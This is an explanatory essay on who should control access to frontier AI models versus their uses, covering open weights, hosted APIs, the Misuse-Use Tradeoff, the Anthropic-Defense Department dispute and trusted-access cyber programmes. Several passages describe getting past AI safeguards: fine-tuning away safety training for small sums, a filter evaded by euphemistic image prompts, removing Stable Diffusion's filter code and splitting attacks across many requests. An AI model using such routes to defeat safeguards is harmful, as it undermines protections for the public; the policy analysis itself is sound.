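# Who should control access to powerful AI systems, and how that differs from controlling their uses

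## Who holds a powerful AI system and how others reach it

A frontier model is one of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models at a given time. The company that builds one must decide whether to limit it to its own staff or open it to a few chosen partners, paying customers, the general public, or anyone with a computer large enough to run it. This is access control, which means deciding which people or organisations may use a system at all, and in what form. Use control governs what those with access may do with the system, through rules, filters, monitoring or penalties. The gatekeeper is whoever can grant, refuse or withdraw access, which for most frontier models today is the company that built them.

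The US company Anthropic uses both kinds of control. Its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced two products that are the same underlying model. Anthropic controls how Fable is used through safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and with these in place it offers Fable to everyone. It controls access to Mythos by requiring organisations that want it for security work or biomedical research to apply through a verification programme.

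### Holding the weights and using a service

The core of a trained model is its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. In a Carnegie Council podcast, Elizabeth Seger, who directs digital policy research at the British think tank Demos, compared the weights to an mp3 file, which is a meaningless string of numbers until a player turns it into music. Weights likewise need software, and hardware to run it on, before they can produce an output.

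A copy is worth more than the comparison suggests, because whoever has one can also change it. Seger said in the same conversation that training a large model from scratch can cost billions of dollars. Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a small set of new examples, costs very little by comparison and can give the model a new skill or remove a restriction.

People who use a model through a service never receive the model's file. Their text goes to the company's computers, which run the model and send back an answer. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) described a model as both information that people can copy and a tool that people can use. A company can let people use the tool without letting them copy the information.

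People who have a model's weights may still be unable to afford the hardware to run it. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Beyond Release* that running Llama 3.1 405B, a large model whose weights Meta had published, took at least eight Nvidia H100 chips, at an upfront cost of $200,000 or more, even with the weights stored at reduced precision. Users can rent the hardware instead or choose a smaller model. Small versions of a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, ran on a personal computer. Permission to download one of the largest models is most useful to people who already have the money or hardware to run it.

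### Forms of access, from company staff to public download

A company's staff use its model first, and sometimes nobody else ever does. The company can log every session, retrain the model or switch it off. Outsiders may not know the model exists, so colleagues may be the only people watching how staff use it. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) noted in *Position Paper* that research on access had concentrated on the public and neglected insiders.

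Developers often give selected partners early access next. TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave about 150 organisations a preview of Mythos from April 2026, two months before it offered a model of that class to the public. OpenAI similarly limits unrestricted versions of its models for cybersecurity work to vetted researchers, governments and companies, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

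The company keeps more control over partners if it gives them a connection to the model rather than a copy. It can cut off a connection, but only a contract limits what partners do with a copy, and such contracts have not held well. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its language model LLaMA to academics and others case by case, "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse", and within a week they had leaked onto the open internet. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) called the leak predictable. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) nevertheless recommends letting only credentialed researchers download some frontier models, an approach that would need to account for the LLaMA leak.

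A paid programming interface, or API, lets outside developers connect their software to a model that stays on the company's servers. The company can monitor what customers send, limit how much they send, change the rules and close accounts. In June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of all traffic on its Mythos-class models. VKTR reports that the purpose is to detect complex attacks, including attempts to defeat the safeguards over many requests. WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Unveils Claude Fable 5 as a Mythos Class AI Model* (2026) points out that the rule also covered customers whose earlier agreements had promised that Anthropic would retain nothing.

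Some companies also sell fine-tuning through such an interface. The customer uploads examples, the company trains an altered version of the model on its own machines, and the customer uses the result without holding the weights. The company can vet the examples beforehand and withdraw the altered model afterwards. Vetting can fail. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite an experiment in which Zhan and colleagues used a fine-tuning service to remove a closed model's safety training. Toh and Jain argue that a provider can at least detect such an attack and revoke the altered model.

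A public chat service reaches the most people, including some who mean harm, because using it takes no technical skill. The company keeps all the control it has over an API and also controls the interface. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June 2026, it routed questions on some risky topics to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that this happens in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and that the filter sometimes catches harmless requests. A company can tighten or loosen such a filter for all users at once, at any time.

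Nearly all of this ends when a model is open-weight, meaning that anyone may download its weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that nobody can roll back all the existing copies, and that the developer cannot guarantee that users will adopt a fix. Licence terms still apply, but *Beyond the Binary* suggests that they give little practical security, citing allegations that Meta's open models were put to military use despite a licence that prohibited it. Safety training can also be undone. Toh and Jain cite work by Lermen and colleagues, who did this to Llama 2-Chat 70B, an earlier Meta model, for less than $200 of computing.

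A developer that publishes weights must therefore check the model's risks before release. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned it for biological, chemical and cyber harm, as an attacker might. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that on most of the biological tests, at least one existing open model already came close to the fine-tuned model's scores. After release, a developer can still trace copies if it has watermarked the weights. But checks on customers pass to the platforms that distribute the model and the firms that run it, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). Users can run the model in private and keep the same version for as long as they wish, and nobody can cut off their access.

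### From GPT-2 to structured access

The present arrangement grew out of a dispute over a model that is tiny by today's standards. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion weights, but declined to publish it. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it feared people would use the model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive language at scale. It released a much smaller version, and in May it adopted what it called staged release, which meant publishing a family of models gradually, with time after each stage to see what happened.

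*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) gives the schedule for OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2. The version with 124 million weights appeared in February, the 355 million version in May, the 774 million version in August and the full model in November. In the meantime, four research organisations studied the larger versions under a legal agreement or through a secure interface. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of the model's text out of ten. The full model scored 6.91 and the version before it 6.72, and this small gain made OpenAI more willing to publish the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda. When OpenAI released the full model, it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far.

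MIT Technology Review reported at the time that some researchers saw OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-2 as a smart precaution and others saw it as a publicity stunt. The lack of misuse does not settle the question, because it is equally consistent with a well-judged delay and a harmless model. The delay's effect also depended on whether others withheld similar models. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. A student in Munich who had planned to publish a replica changed his mind after talking to researchers, but a group at Brown University went ahead and released a similar model.

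In June 2020, OpenAI kept the weights of GPT-3 and sold access to the model through an API. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons: the revenue would pay for research, the model was too expensive for most people to run themselves, and hosting it would let the company respond to misuse. OpenAI approved customers individually, reviewed each application before it went live, and cut off applications used for harassment or spam. Both commercial interest and caution favored an API, so it is hard to say how much each influenced the decision.

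Shevlane supplied the theory two years later, defining structured access as a controlled interaction between a user and an AI system. The interaction must prevent harmful use and stop the user from getting round the restrictions by modifying or rebuilding the system. He argued that withholding selected pieces of information could not achieve this, because no amount of information enables only the good uses. His example was DialoGPT, a chatbot whose makers at Microsoft, worried about offensive output, withheld the last piece of code needed to produce text when they published it. Users could not generate text unless they found a substitute for the code online, and those who did could use the chatbot without restriction.

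By that standard GPT-2 did not count as structured access. Its smaller versions were worse at everything, the harmless tasks included, and nothing prevented users from altering them. Hosting also helps with an old difficulty in technology policy, the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that by the time a technology's effects are plain they are past reversing. The developer of a hosted model can still withdraw it at that point, as Shevlane, in *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, observed. (His phrase "use controls" is wider than use control as defined above, since it also takes in who may use the system.)

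### Who decides, and what it means to democratise AI

Structured access lets a gatekeeper control who may use a system and what they may do with it, but it does not determine who the gatekeeper should be. Anthropic, for example, could hand its application process for Mythos to a government ministry without changing the application form. Shevlane noted that OpenAI chose for itself which uses of GPT-3 to permit, but that it could have delegated the choice to a neutral third party, and that governments could in time rule some uses out. Toh and Jain go further and want independent evaluation bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, to set the levels of access.

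The phrase "democratising AI" tends to blur these questions. Companies as different as Microsoft, Meta and the image-generation firm Stability AI have all said they want to democratise AI, and Seger, Ovadya and colleagues found that people use the phrase with four separate meanings.

- Democratising *use* means making AI easy for many people to use, as in Microsoft's plan to build it into every application.
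- Democratising *development* means letting more people build and adapt models. More than a thousand volunteers spent a year making BLOOM, a language model that works in 46 languages.
- Democratising *profits* means spreading the money, through taxes or through a pledge such as the proposed Windfall Clause, under which a firm would donate part of any profits above a set share of world output, for instance 1%.
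- Democratising *governance* means spreading influence over the decisions themselves, including decisions about use, development and profits.

Governance can conflict with the other three aims. A public that has a say may vote for restriction, as publics often have. Seger and colleagues cite legal limits on certain medicines and treaty limits on nuclear weapons. Their AI example is drug-discovery software, which is directly useful to a fairly small group of researchers but which others can easily use to find new toxins. A community might reasonably license a few people to run it and make the resulting medicines available to everyone. Where the aims conflict, Seger and colleagues give governance precedence, and they suggest that speakers who only mean "available to everyone" should say "broad accessibility".

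Shevlane reached a similar conclusion from legal theory. A person who downloads a model gains the freedom to do as they like with their own copy, but no power over what anyone else does with theirs. Publication also closes off later choices, because people can't recall the copies even if they vote to.

None of this shows that a public would choose restriction, and it might well choose openness. It is also not obvious which public should be asked, since, as Kembery and colleagues stress, a poor decision about access in one country creates risks in all the others.

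The main proposals for who should decide come to five:

- Developers should decide, because they know their own systems and can act quickly.
- Governments should decide, because they can make binding rules and answer to voters.
- Nobody should decide, because wide access, usually through open weights, leaves no gatekeeper to abuse the position.
- Citizens chosen by lot should decide, or at least advise, after hearing evidence and deliberating together in a citizens' panel.
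- Several parties should have to agree, under an arrangement called split control, so that none of them can use or release a system without the consent of others.

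## Restricting users compared with restricting uses

A company worried that criminals will use its language model to write scam emails can refuse to serve known scammers, or it can serve everyone and block requests for scam emails. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) calls the first a user restriction and the second a usage restriction. User restrictions are a form of access control, and usage restrictions are a form of use control.

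To restrict users, a company has to know who they are. It might check new customers against lists of known scammers, or against the US Entity List, a list of foreign organisations that face trade restrictions. To restrict uses, it has to recognise harmful requests or answers, usually with an automatic filter. Filters block some harmless requests and miss some harmful ones. In 2023 the filter on OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 blocked a request for a picture of Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat, while someone who wanted a violent picture could ask for a horse lying in a puddle of red liquid.

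Some requests are harmful or harmless depending on who makes them. A question about how to hack a network might come from a criminal or from the security staff who defend it, and nobody can tell which from the wording alone. Knowing who the user is helps, but a background check only predicts what a person will do, and a customer with a clean record may still misuse the system.

### The Misuse Chain

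Anderljung and Hazell place both kinds of restriction in a sequence they call the Misuse Chain. Someone first acquires the capability to do harm, then misuses it, and the misuse causes harm. Afterwards, others respond by punishing the person responsible or helping the victims.

Anderljung and Hazell's *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse* uses the example of pornographic deepfakes, fake sexual images of real people. At the capability stage, a developer can stop its image generator from producing sexual images and keep the weights private so users cannot remove the block. At the harm stage, social media companies can find the images and stop people from sharing them. At the response stage, the developer can close the offender's account and, in the worst cases, a court can impose a sentence.

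User and usage restrictions both belong to the capability stage, because both limit what a person can get a model to do. Use control can also come later, at the response stage, in the form of penalties. Access control mostly comes early, although a company can also close an account after an offence.

The capability stage also covers things other than the model. A government can restrict the chips needed to train a model or the chemicals needed to make a toxin, and a social media company can require identification before it opens an account. *Protecting society from AI misuse* (Anderljung, Hazell and von Knebel, 2025), a later journal version with a third author, adds DNA synthesis screening, in which companies that make DNA to order check what their customers are asking for. It keeps the Misuse Chain and the case for restricting some capabilities, but describes such restrictions a little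 more cautiously, as warranted "in some circumstances".

Measures at the first stage can make the later ones work better. If a developer puts an invisible watermark in its model's images, social media companies can label or remove those images more reliably. If it records the model's outputs, it can tell police with a warrant which customer produced a particular text. Such measures barely affect honest users, though the records raise privacy concerns.

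### How the two controls depend on each other

A company can enforce rules about use by restricting access. Anderljung and Hazell suggest that it look at a user's behaviour over many requests, since a hundred odd requests may be strong evidence of misuse even though a single one is weak evidence. The company can then investigate the user or reduce their access. Reducing access works only if the company can tell users apart, because otherwise an offender can open another account.

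A company that controls who can use its model also needs to control how they use it. Approved customers can change their plans, share a password or have it stolen, and the company will not find out if it never checks how the model is used.

Releasing a model's weights weakens restrictions on both users and uses, because the developer can no longer cut anyone off or keep its filters in place. In early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, users could disable the safety filter by removing a few lines of code. Laws against harmful acts and controls on physical ingredients still apply, but the developer can't enforce them.

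Drug-discovery software shows how the two controls could work together. In 2021 two researchers took MegaSyn, a program that designs new molecules and normally penalises toxic ones, and changed it to reward toxicity. Within a few hours, running on a 2015 MacBook, it had produced more than 40,000 toxins, some of them predicted to be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. Anderljung and Hazell propose that developers offer such programs only as a hosted service. A filter would hold back any molecule above a certain toxicity, and researchers who develop treatments for poisoning could apply to see those results. The filter would restrict uses for most people, and the approval process would decide who was exempt. But the two researchers had built MegaSyn from public data and software, so a determined person could build another. Anderljung and Hazell reply that it is still worth reducing the number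 of people able to cause harm.

### Weighing misuse prevented against use lost

Nearly every restriction also blocks some legitimate use, which Anderljung and Hazell call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. They propose to measure it by multiplying two ratios:

Misuse-Use Tradeoff = Value Ratio × Targetedness Ratio

Value Ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)

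Targetedness Ratio = (% of misuses caught ÷ % of legitimate uses caught) × (average effect on misuses ÷ average effect on uses)

The Value Ratio compares the harm people do with a system to the good they do with it. The Targetedness Ratio measures how well a restriction hits the harm and misses the good. A higher score means a stronger case for the restriction. (The paper's verbal definition of targetedness turns the fraction upside down, dividing lost use by prevented misuse, which would give clumsy restrictions the higher score. The equation is the version that fits the argument.)

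Multiplied out, the score is the harm a restriction prevents divided by the value it destroys. A score above 1 means the restriction does more good than damage, not counting the cost of running it.

In an example with invented numbers, a model has 100,000 legitimate uses that each produce 1 unit of value and 100 misuses that each do 500 units of harm, so the Value Ratio is 0.5. The developer can vet users, which stops 80% of the misuses and 10% of the legitimate uses, or filter requests, which stops 50% of the misuses and 1% of the legitimate uses. The example assumes that any use that is stopped is stopped completely.

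| Measure | Harm prevented | Value lost | Score | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vetting users | 40,000 | 10,000 | 4 | 30,000 |
| Filtering requests | 25,000 | 1,000 | 25 | 24,000 |
| Both | 45,000 | 10,900 | about 4.1 | 34,100 |

The filter scores six times as high as vetting, but vetting leaves society better off by 6,000. Because the score is a ratio, a small, precise restriction can score very well and still leave most of the harm in place. The score can show whether a restriction is worth having at all, but not which of two is better. The developer in this example would do best to use both, provided the filter works as well on people who pass the vetting as on everyone else.

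The ranking also depends on how much harm each misuse does. If that harm were 200 instead of 500, the filter would have a net benefit of 9,000 and vetting only 6,000. The two are equal at 300. Above that, vetting is better because stopping a few more dangerous users outweighs turning away many honest ones, which is the basic reason to control access to systems that could do very serious harm.

Displacement can reverse the result again. Suppose that half the misusers the developer stops do the same harm with another model, which gets easier as the cost of copying capabilities falls. If each misuse does 500 in harm, the net benefit of vetting drops to 10,000 and that of the filter to 11,500. Real developers know none of these figures well, and they are least certain about the worst misuses. These are rare, and their average harm may depend almost entirely on a guess about the largest one.

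### The case for regulating uses only

Some people think the law should leave access to AI systems alone and restrict only what people do with them. Anderljung and Hazell give much of the argument for this view, though they favour restricting some capabilities. A restriction on a capability applies before anyone has done anything, so it has to treat honest and dishonest people much alike. Someone who intervenes after the system has been used knows more, such as what the user produced and did with it. Societies mostly deal with deliberate harm after the fact. The police spend more time finding and punishing crimes than preventing people from acquiring the means to commit them.

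Email and credit cards are good precedents for restricting uses rather than users. Anyone can send email, including fraudsters, and filtering at the receiving end keeps it usable. Researchers at Microsoft and Google estimated that people would encounter 300 times as much spam if companies did not invest in fighting it. US law lets credit card holders dispute unauthorised charges above $50, which gives banks a reason to invest in security without anyone having to screen shoppers for honesty. Legislators can also create new offences as new harms appear, as several jurisdictions have for deepfake pornography.

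Another drawback of access control is that fewer outsiders can find out what is wrong with frontier models if developers keep academics away from them for fear of misuse.

An essay on model regulation in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* in early 2026 adds an argument based on US free speech law. American courts have treated source code as a form of expression, so a law requiring permission to publish a model might violate the First Amendment, which limits the government's power over speech. A law against committing fraud with a model would not have this problem. The argument applies to governments that forbid publication, not to companies that choose to keep their weights private. It is also less clear that a file of weights, which no person can read, counts as expression the way source code does.

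The main reply is that some harms can be neither undone nor adequately punished. A prison sentence does not help people killed in a chemical attack, and the threat of prison does little to deter an attacker who expects to die too, or who lives in a country that will not extradite them. Defence may not help much either. Anderljung and Hazell point out that nuclear weapons are difficult to defend against, which is why governments try to stop others from getting them. They think restrictions on capabilities are most justified when the potential harm is large, later measures work badly, and the restriction can be well targeted.

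A supporter of use-only regulation can answer that the dangerous step is often physical. A list of toxins can kill people only if someone makes one of them, so governments could control the ingredients and leave the software open. Anderljung and Hazell partly agree, saying that for toxins, controlling the ingredients probably matters even more than controlling the software. This answer works less well for cyberattacks, because the attacker needs no ingredient that a supplier could refuse to sell.

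Regulating only how AI is used works best for limited harms that can be traced and put right. It also assumes a government that is able and willing to enforce the rules, which is harder to assume when the user is itself a government.

### Anthropic and the US Defense Department

In 2026 Anthropic and the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, fought over what the Department could do with a model it already had. Constantin's report *Anthropic* (2026), which covers emails between the two sides, describes a fight over guardrails rather than access. The export-control directive of June 2026, by contrast, concerned who could have access.

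According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024. In March 2025, the Department began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. The Department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

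Anthropic let the Department use Claude for purposes it did not allow ordinary customers, including offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. It kept two prohibitions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, which broadly means letting AI select and attack people without a human decision. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had given up nearly all the technical means it keeps for controlling how ordinary customers use its models. It could not see what the Department typed into Claude, and it could not change or shut down a model after delivery.

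In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing putting Claude on the Department's GenAI.mil platform. The Department wanted Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put similar wording into every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two prohibitions.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Department. Amodei wrote that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given the possible consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, he argued that AI enables things that existing law "was not written to address", and Anthropic also worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Amodei offered several times to help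 the Department move to another supplier.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would either label the company a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. He was thus threatening to treat Claude either as a danger to national security or as essential to it.

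Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Defense Department and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. This went far beyond ending a contract, since it covered work unrelated to defence. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they had doubts about working with it, and the company estimated that it could lose billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

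The Department's case rested on a four-page memorandum in which Michael argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. He also complained that the company had wanted an approval role in operations. He later said that Anthropic's leaders had stated in December that the Department would have to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the prohibitions. A military would understandably dislike that arrangement.

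Michael also gave as a reason that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) links this to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding. Amodei had told the Department before the ban that the company did not object to that use.

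Officials did not always behave as if they feared sabotage. On March 4, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei to say "I think we are very close here". In April the government was discussing the use of Anthropic's Mythos, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun to deploy it.

### Two courts and two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the Department had relied on two laws, and Congress had assigned challenges under one of them to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

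The older law, which the California court considered, defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. She found that the company did not meet the definition, and that the government had unconstitutionally punished it for criticising the Department in public. By then the Department had dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with a model in use, and argued instead that the company might tamper with a future version. Lin pointed out that the Department tests each new version before using it. CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic* reports that she barred the government from enforcing the measures. She said the Department was still free to choose another supplier.

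The D.C. Circuit, by contrast, refused in April to suspend the designation while the case continued. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference with military procurement during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May.

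On September 25 the court ruled for the Department by two votes to one. The 2018 law at issue covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Bot Mutiny reports that the majority held that the law requires no bad motive, and that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why". Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the Department will need new versions. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's conclusion that the Department "reasonably feared" such manipulation. The majority also rejected the free-speech claim because, in its view, the Department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

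Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside the other verbs in the law, such as "sabotage", and concluded that it means deception. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. The majority's reading is hard to limit to this case, because every developer shapes its model through training and most have a usage policy.

The rulings do not formally contradict each other, since they concern different laws, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower one. The Department can therefore keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work for it, while Lin's order blocks the wider ban and the business boycott. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. Morse (2026) wrote on November 20, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that the full court would probably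 agree, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### Who should set limits on a state's uses

Lin considered whether the government had broken the law by punishing a supplier, and the D.C. Circuit considered whether the Department had the power to exclude one, but neither court decided who should set the limits.

The argument for letting the state set the limits rests on accountability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can question a defence secretary, but the public has no comparable power over Amodei. The America First Policy Institute, which filed the only outside brief supporting the government in Washington, accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business. It objects to a company becoming embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Amodei accepted part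 of this argument, writing that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

However, a limit of "all lawful uses" restricts a government only as much as the law does, and the government that wants to use the model is also the first to interpret that law. If Amodei is right that surveillance law has not caught up with AI, a use could be lawful only because no legislature has considered it. Secrecy makes this worse, because courts and voters can hardly object to a use they don't know about.

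Anthropic's two prohibitions also have different justifications. The prohibition on autonomous weapons is based mainly on a claim about reliability. A developer knows a good deal about how its own model fails, and the Department could test the claim and reject it if a later model performed well enough. The prohibition on domestic surveillance is based mainly on a view about what a government should be allowed to do to its citizens. Anthropic has no special expertise on that question and nobody elected it, so its objection is a better argument for Congress to pass a law than for a company to put a permanent limit in its contracts. Until Congress does, either the company's limit applies or the Department can do whatever it considers lawful.

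A supplier's limit applies only to its own product. The Department can go to a competitor, and Hegseth told Amodei that it had many to choose from. That weakens the complaint about a veto, because a customer with other suppliers still controls its operations. It also means one company's refusal will not prevent a use that its competitors are willing to support.

A refusal can still force a government to argue its case in public, as this one did, but only if suppliers can withstand the consequences. Henderson warned that whichever company replaces Anthropic will have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. Anthropic similarly argues in its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. By threatening a supplier's other business, the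 Department can influence the terms on which that company sells to everyone, rather than just setting terms for its own purchases, as it would if it simply bought from someone else.

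## The case for letting developers choose who gets access

The Defense Department could threaten Anthropic's business when it wanted fewer restrictions, but most customers who want more than the public version of a model can only apply to the developer and wait. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each ran a trusted-access programme, which gives vetted users a model or ability that the company withholds from the public. Both programmes are for cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders often need the same help.

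Developers' first argument for choosing their own users is that they can act early, because they learn what a model can do before anyone else. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the programme's April 7 announcement, reports that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in the preceding weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks. A licensing law would have taken far longer, and in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) Anthropic expected many competitors to have similar models within six to twelve months. OpenAI also acted quickly on its own test results. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that in August the company postponed a model called Astra after safety testing showed critical hacking abilities.

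A developer that hosts its model can also monitor approved users and revoke their access. A government agency would have to ask the developer to do both. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) adds that the risk of a cyber capability depends on the user as well as the model, so a company that can verify its users can safely offer them more capability.

When a developer acts quickly, though, outsiders have little time to check its decisions. On June 2 Anthropic wrote that no developer it knew of had yet built safeguards strong enough for the general release of a Mythos-class model. On June 9 it released one, Fable 5, with filters that an Anthropic manager described to Axios as deliberately conservative. The filters may well have been ready by then, but a week was very little time for anyone outside the company to check its change of judgement.

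### Differential access

Developers know their models much better than they know hospitals, banks or the volunteers who maintain open-source software. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, sets out a procedure for choosing among such users. It proposes differential access, giving defenders a capability earlier or more fully than likely attackers. It criticizes developers for asking how criminals might misuse a capability but seldom asking which defenders could safely use it. If developers withhold the capability from everyone, attackers may still steal a model, build one, or use an open one just behind the frontier, and defenders will have nothing to match them.

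The procedure has six steps:

1. The developer measures the model's cyber skills on a scale from 0 (none) to 6 (those of a well-resourced state), adapted from the UK's AI Security Institute. The highest score counts, so the developer treats a model that scores 2 in one area and 5 in another as a 5.
2. It sets a specific goal, such as reducing flaws in widely used open-source libraries. A narrow goal shortens the list of people who could help.
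3. It rates those candidates on maturity, meaning how securely and competently they would use the model, and on criticality, meaning how much other people depend on them.
4. It chooses one of three settings: Promote Access, Manage Access or Deny by Default.
5. It plans the practical support, such as early access, subsidies or help with building products.
6. It puts technical controls in place, such as identity checks and monitoring.

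Promote Access suits capabilities that add little risk, for example because open models already have them. The developer encourages defenders to use the model and may publish it. Under Manage Access, different users get different versions of the model. The maker of a major operating system might get one with almost no safeguards, while a security start-up could use its version to write a demonstration of a flaw but not a plan for attacking a particular target. Everyone else would get the ordinary version.

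Deny by Default is for extreme cases, such as a model that would give a criminal gang the abilities of a state. Only a few defenders may use the model, under close supervision. In one variant, the operator keeps the model almost entirely to itself and runs simulated attacks on other organisations' networks as a service, so those organisations learn their weaknesses without using the model themselves.

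A developer first decides who gets access based on the model's capability level, and can then adjust that decision based on the user's rating. It might give a risky model to a mature software supplier but refuse it to a small business. It can also add filters to make a weaker version suitable for the public, as Anthropic did with Fable.

*Asymmetry by Design* would first prioritise what it calls keystone defenders, which are both mature and critical, and critical organisations that need help, such as many energy companies. Independent researchers and other skilled but less critical defenders would come next. However, the scale in the first step is only a stand-in for risk, because the damage a skilled model could do depends partly on how quickly organisations repair their software, and a developer has no special knowledge of that.

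### Project Glasswing

Anthropic began with something close to Deny by Default. It announced Glasswing with eleven outside partners: four of the largest technology companies (Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon's cloud business), three hardware makers (Nvidia, Cisco and Broadcom), two security firms (Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike), the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. In June it invited about 150 more, in over 15 countries, adding power, water and healthcare. (The figure of 150 that TechSpot gave for the April preview seems to be this second group.)

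The new partners had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before they could start. Anthropic said it chose them because of the damage an attack on their software could do, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It gave them access to a model that the public could not use, for jobs such as searching their own code for flaws and simulating attacks on their systems. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of text) of input and $125 per million of output.

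### Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

OpenAI wanted many more users from the start. It opened its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026, and said in April that it was expanding access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them. OpenAI argued that it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and promised to rely on identity checks and objective criteria, which it would automate over time.

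OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows what approved users could get its models to do in May. OpenAI asked the models for a working attack on a flaw that the developers of React, a widely used web framework, had already made public. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refused and offered a harmless scanner instead. GPT-5.5 with trusted access wrote the attack, but would not run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for specialists, set up the live attack as well.

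In August OpenAI divided the programme, by then part of a wider effort called Daybreak, into two tiers. Daybreak Blue removes the filters around a general model, and Daybreak Red provides models that OpenAI has trained for security work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a test with advanced requests, such as asking for ways to bypass a login or chain several flaws into one attack. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% of them with its filters and 2.0% under Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, under Red, completed 95.0%.

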